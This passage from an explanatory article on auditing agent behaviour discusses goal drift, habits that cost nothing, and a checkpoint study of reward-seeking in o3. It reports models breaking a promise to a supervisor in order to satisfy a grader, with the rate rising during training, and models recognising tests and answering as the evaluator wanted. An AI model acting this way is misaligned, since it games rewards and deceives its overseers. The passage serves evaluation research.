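An agent's recent activity can also be mistaken for a trained habit. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports that earlier versions of its robot policy often finished a movement after the instruction had changed. The newer version moved briefly towards the old target and then corrected itself. Language-model agents can show a similar effect over a longer period. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, had agents work on a temporary goal before returning to their assigned one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the further they drifted from the assignment. An auditor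 should therefore present the conflict at the start of some episodes and later in others.

### Habits that cost nothing

A habit of choosing one action over another can survive when both earn the same reward. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in grids that contained a useless key. One grid had two equally short paths to the goal, with the key on one of them. Across these tests, useless objects like the key systematically changed the agents' behaviour. Keys are usually worth collecting in stories and games, so this tendency may come from human text, but the tests don't establish its origin.

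The auditor can bring such a habit into conflict with the reward by gradually lowering the reward for following it, for instance by lengthening the Mill Street route, and noting when the robot switches. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes Mill Street 90% of the time and its anchor is 0.2 × KL(policy‖reference). For a single decision, the best anchored policy would use both streets equally once the reward for Mill Street was 0.44 lower than for the other street. If the robot switches only when the gap is much larger, its training may have stopped early, or it may not detect the extra distance.

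As with a planted marker, the auditor should also check that the cloned policy has the habit. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared how language-model agents handle 86 everyday tasks with many acceptable solutions, including whether they ask questions first or search the web. Fine-tuning on another model's recorded work changed only some of a model's habits, so the auditor can't reliably infer the reference policy's habits from the demonstrators' behaviour.

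### A before-and-after test on a language model

The most thorough recent conflict test compares checkpoints from the same reinforcement learning run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model with no safety training did what their developers intended or what they believed the *grader*, the program that scores their work, would reward. Neither option is a demonstrator's habit, but the design is well suited to auditing imitation.

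They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and could finish a programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Difference |
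|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 attempts per condition, the margins of error on these differences are roughly 7 and 5 points, so chance can't explain the increase. In a separate test of programming style, the effect of conflicts involving the grader also grew during training, while the effect of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply responded more to any document.

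Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known authority. An early version, which described only one authority's preference, failed because the models acted as if the authority they were trained to please agreed with whichever one the documents described. Describing two authorities with opposing preferences mostly solved this, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. Engineers could check a conflict test for robots in the same way, by first running it on small agents trained only on demonstrations or only on reward.

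The test requires permission to fine-tune the model, which many auditors lack. Stating the conflict in the prompt is easier, but some models recognised the prompt as a test and chose the answer they thought the evaluator wanted. Because the wording may also matter, *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) presents the same conflict in several forms, from a few lines of text to a simulated mailbox. If an agent follows a habit in one form and the reward in another, the auditor should report the rate for each form separately, since the average may describe neither.
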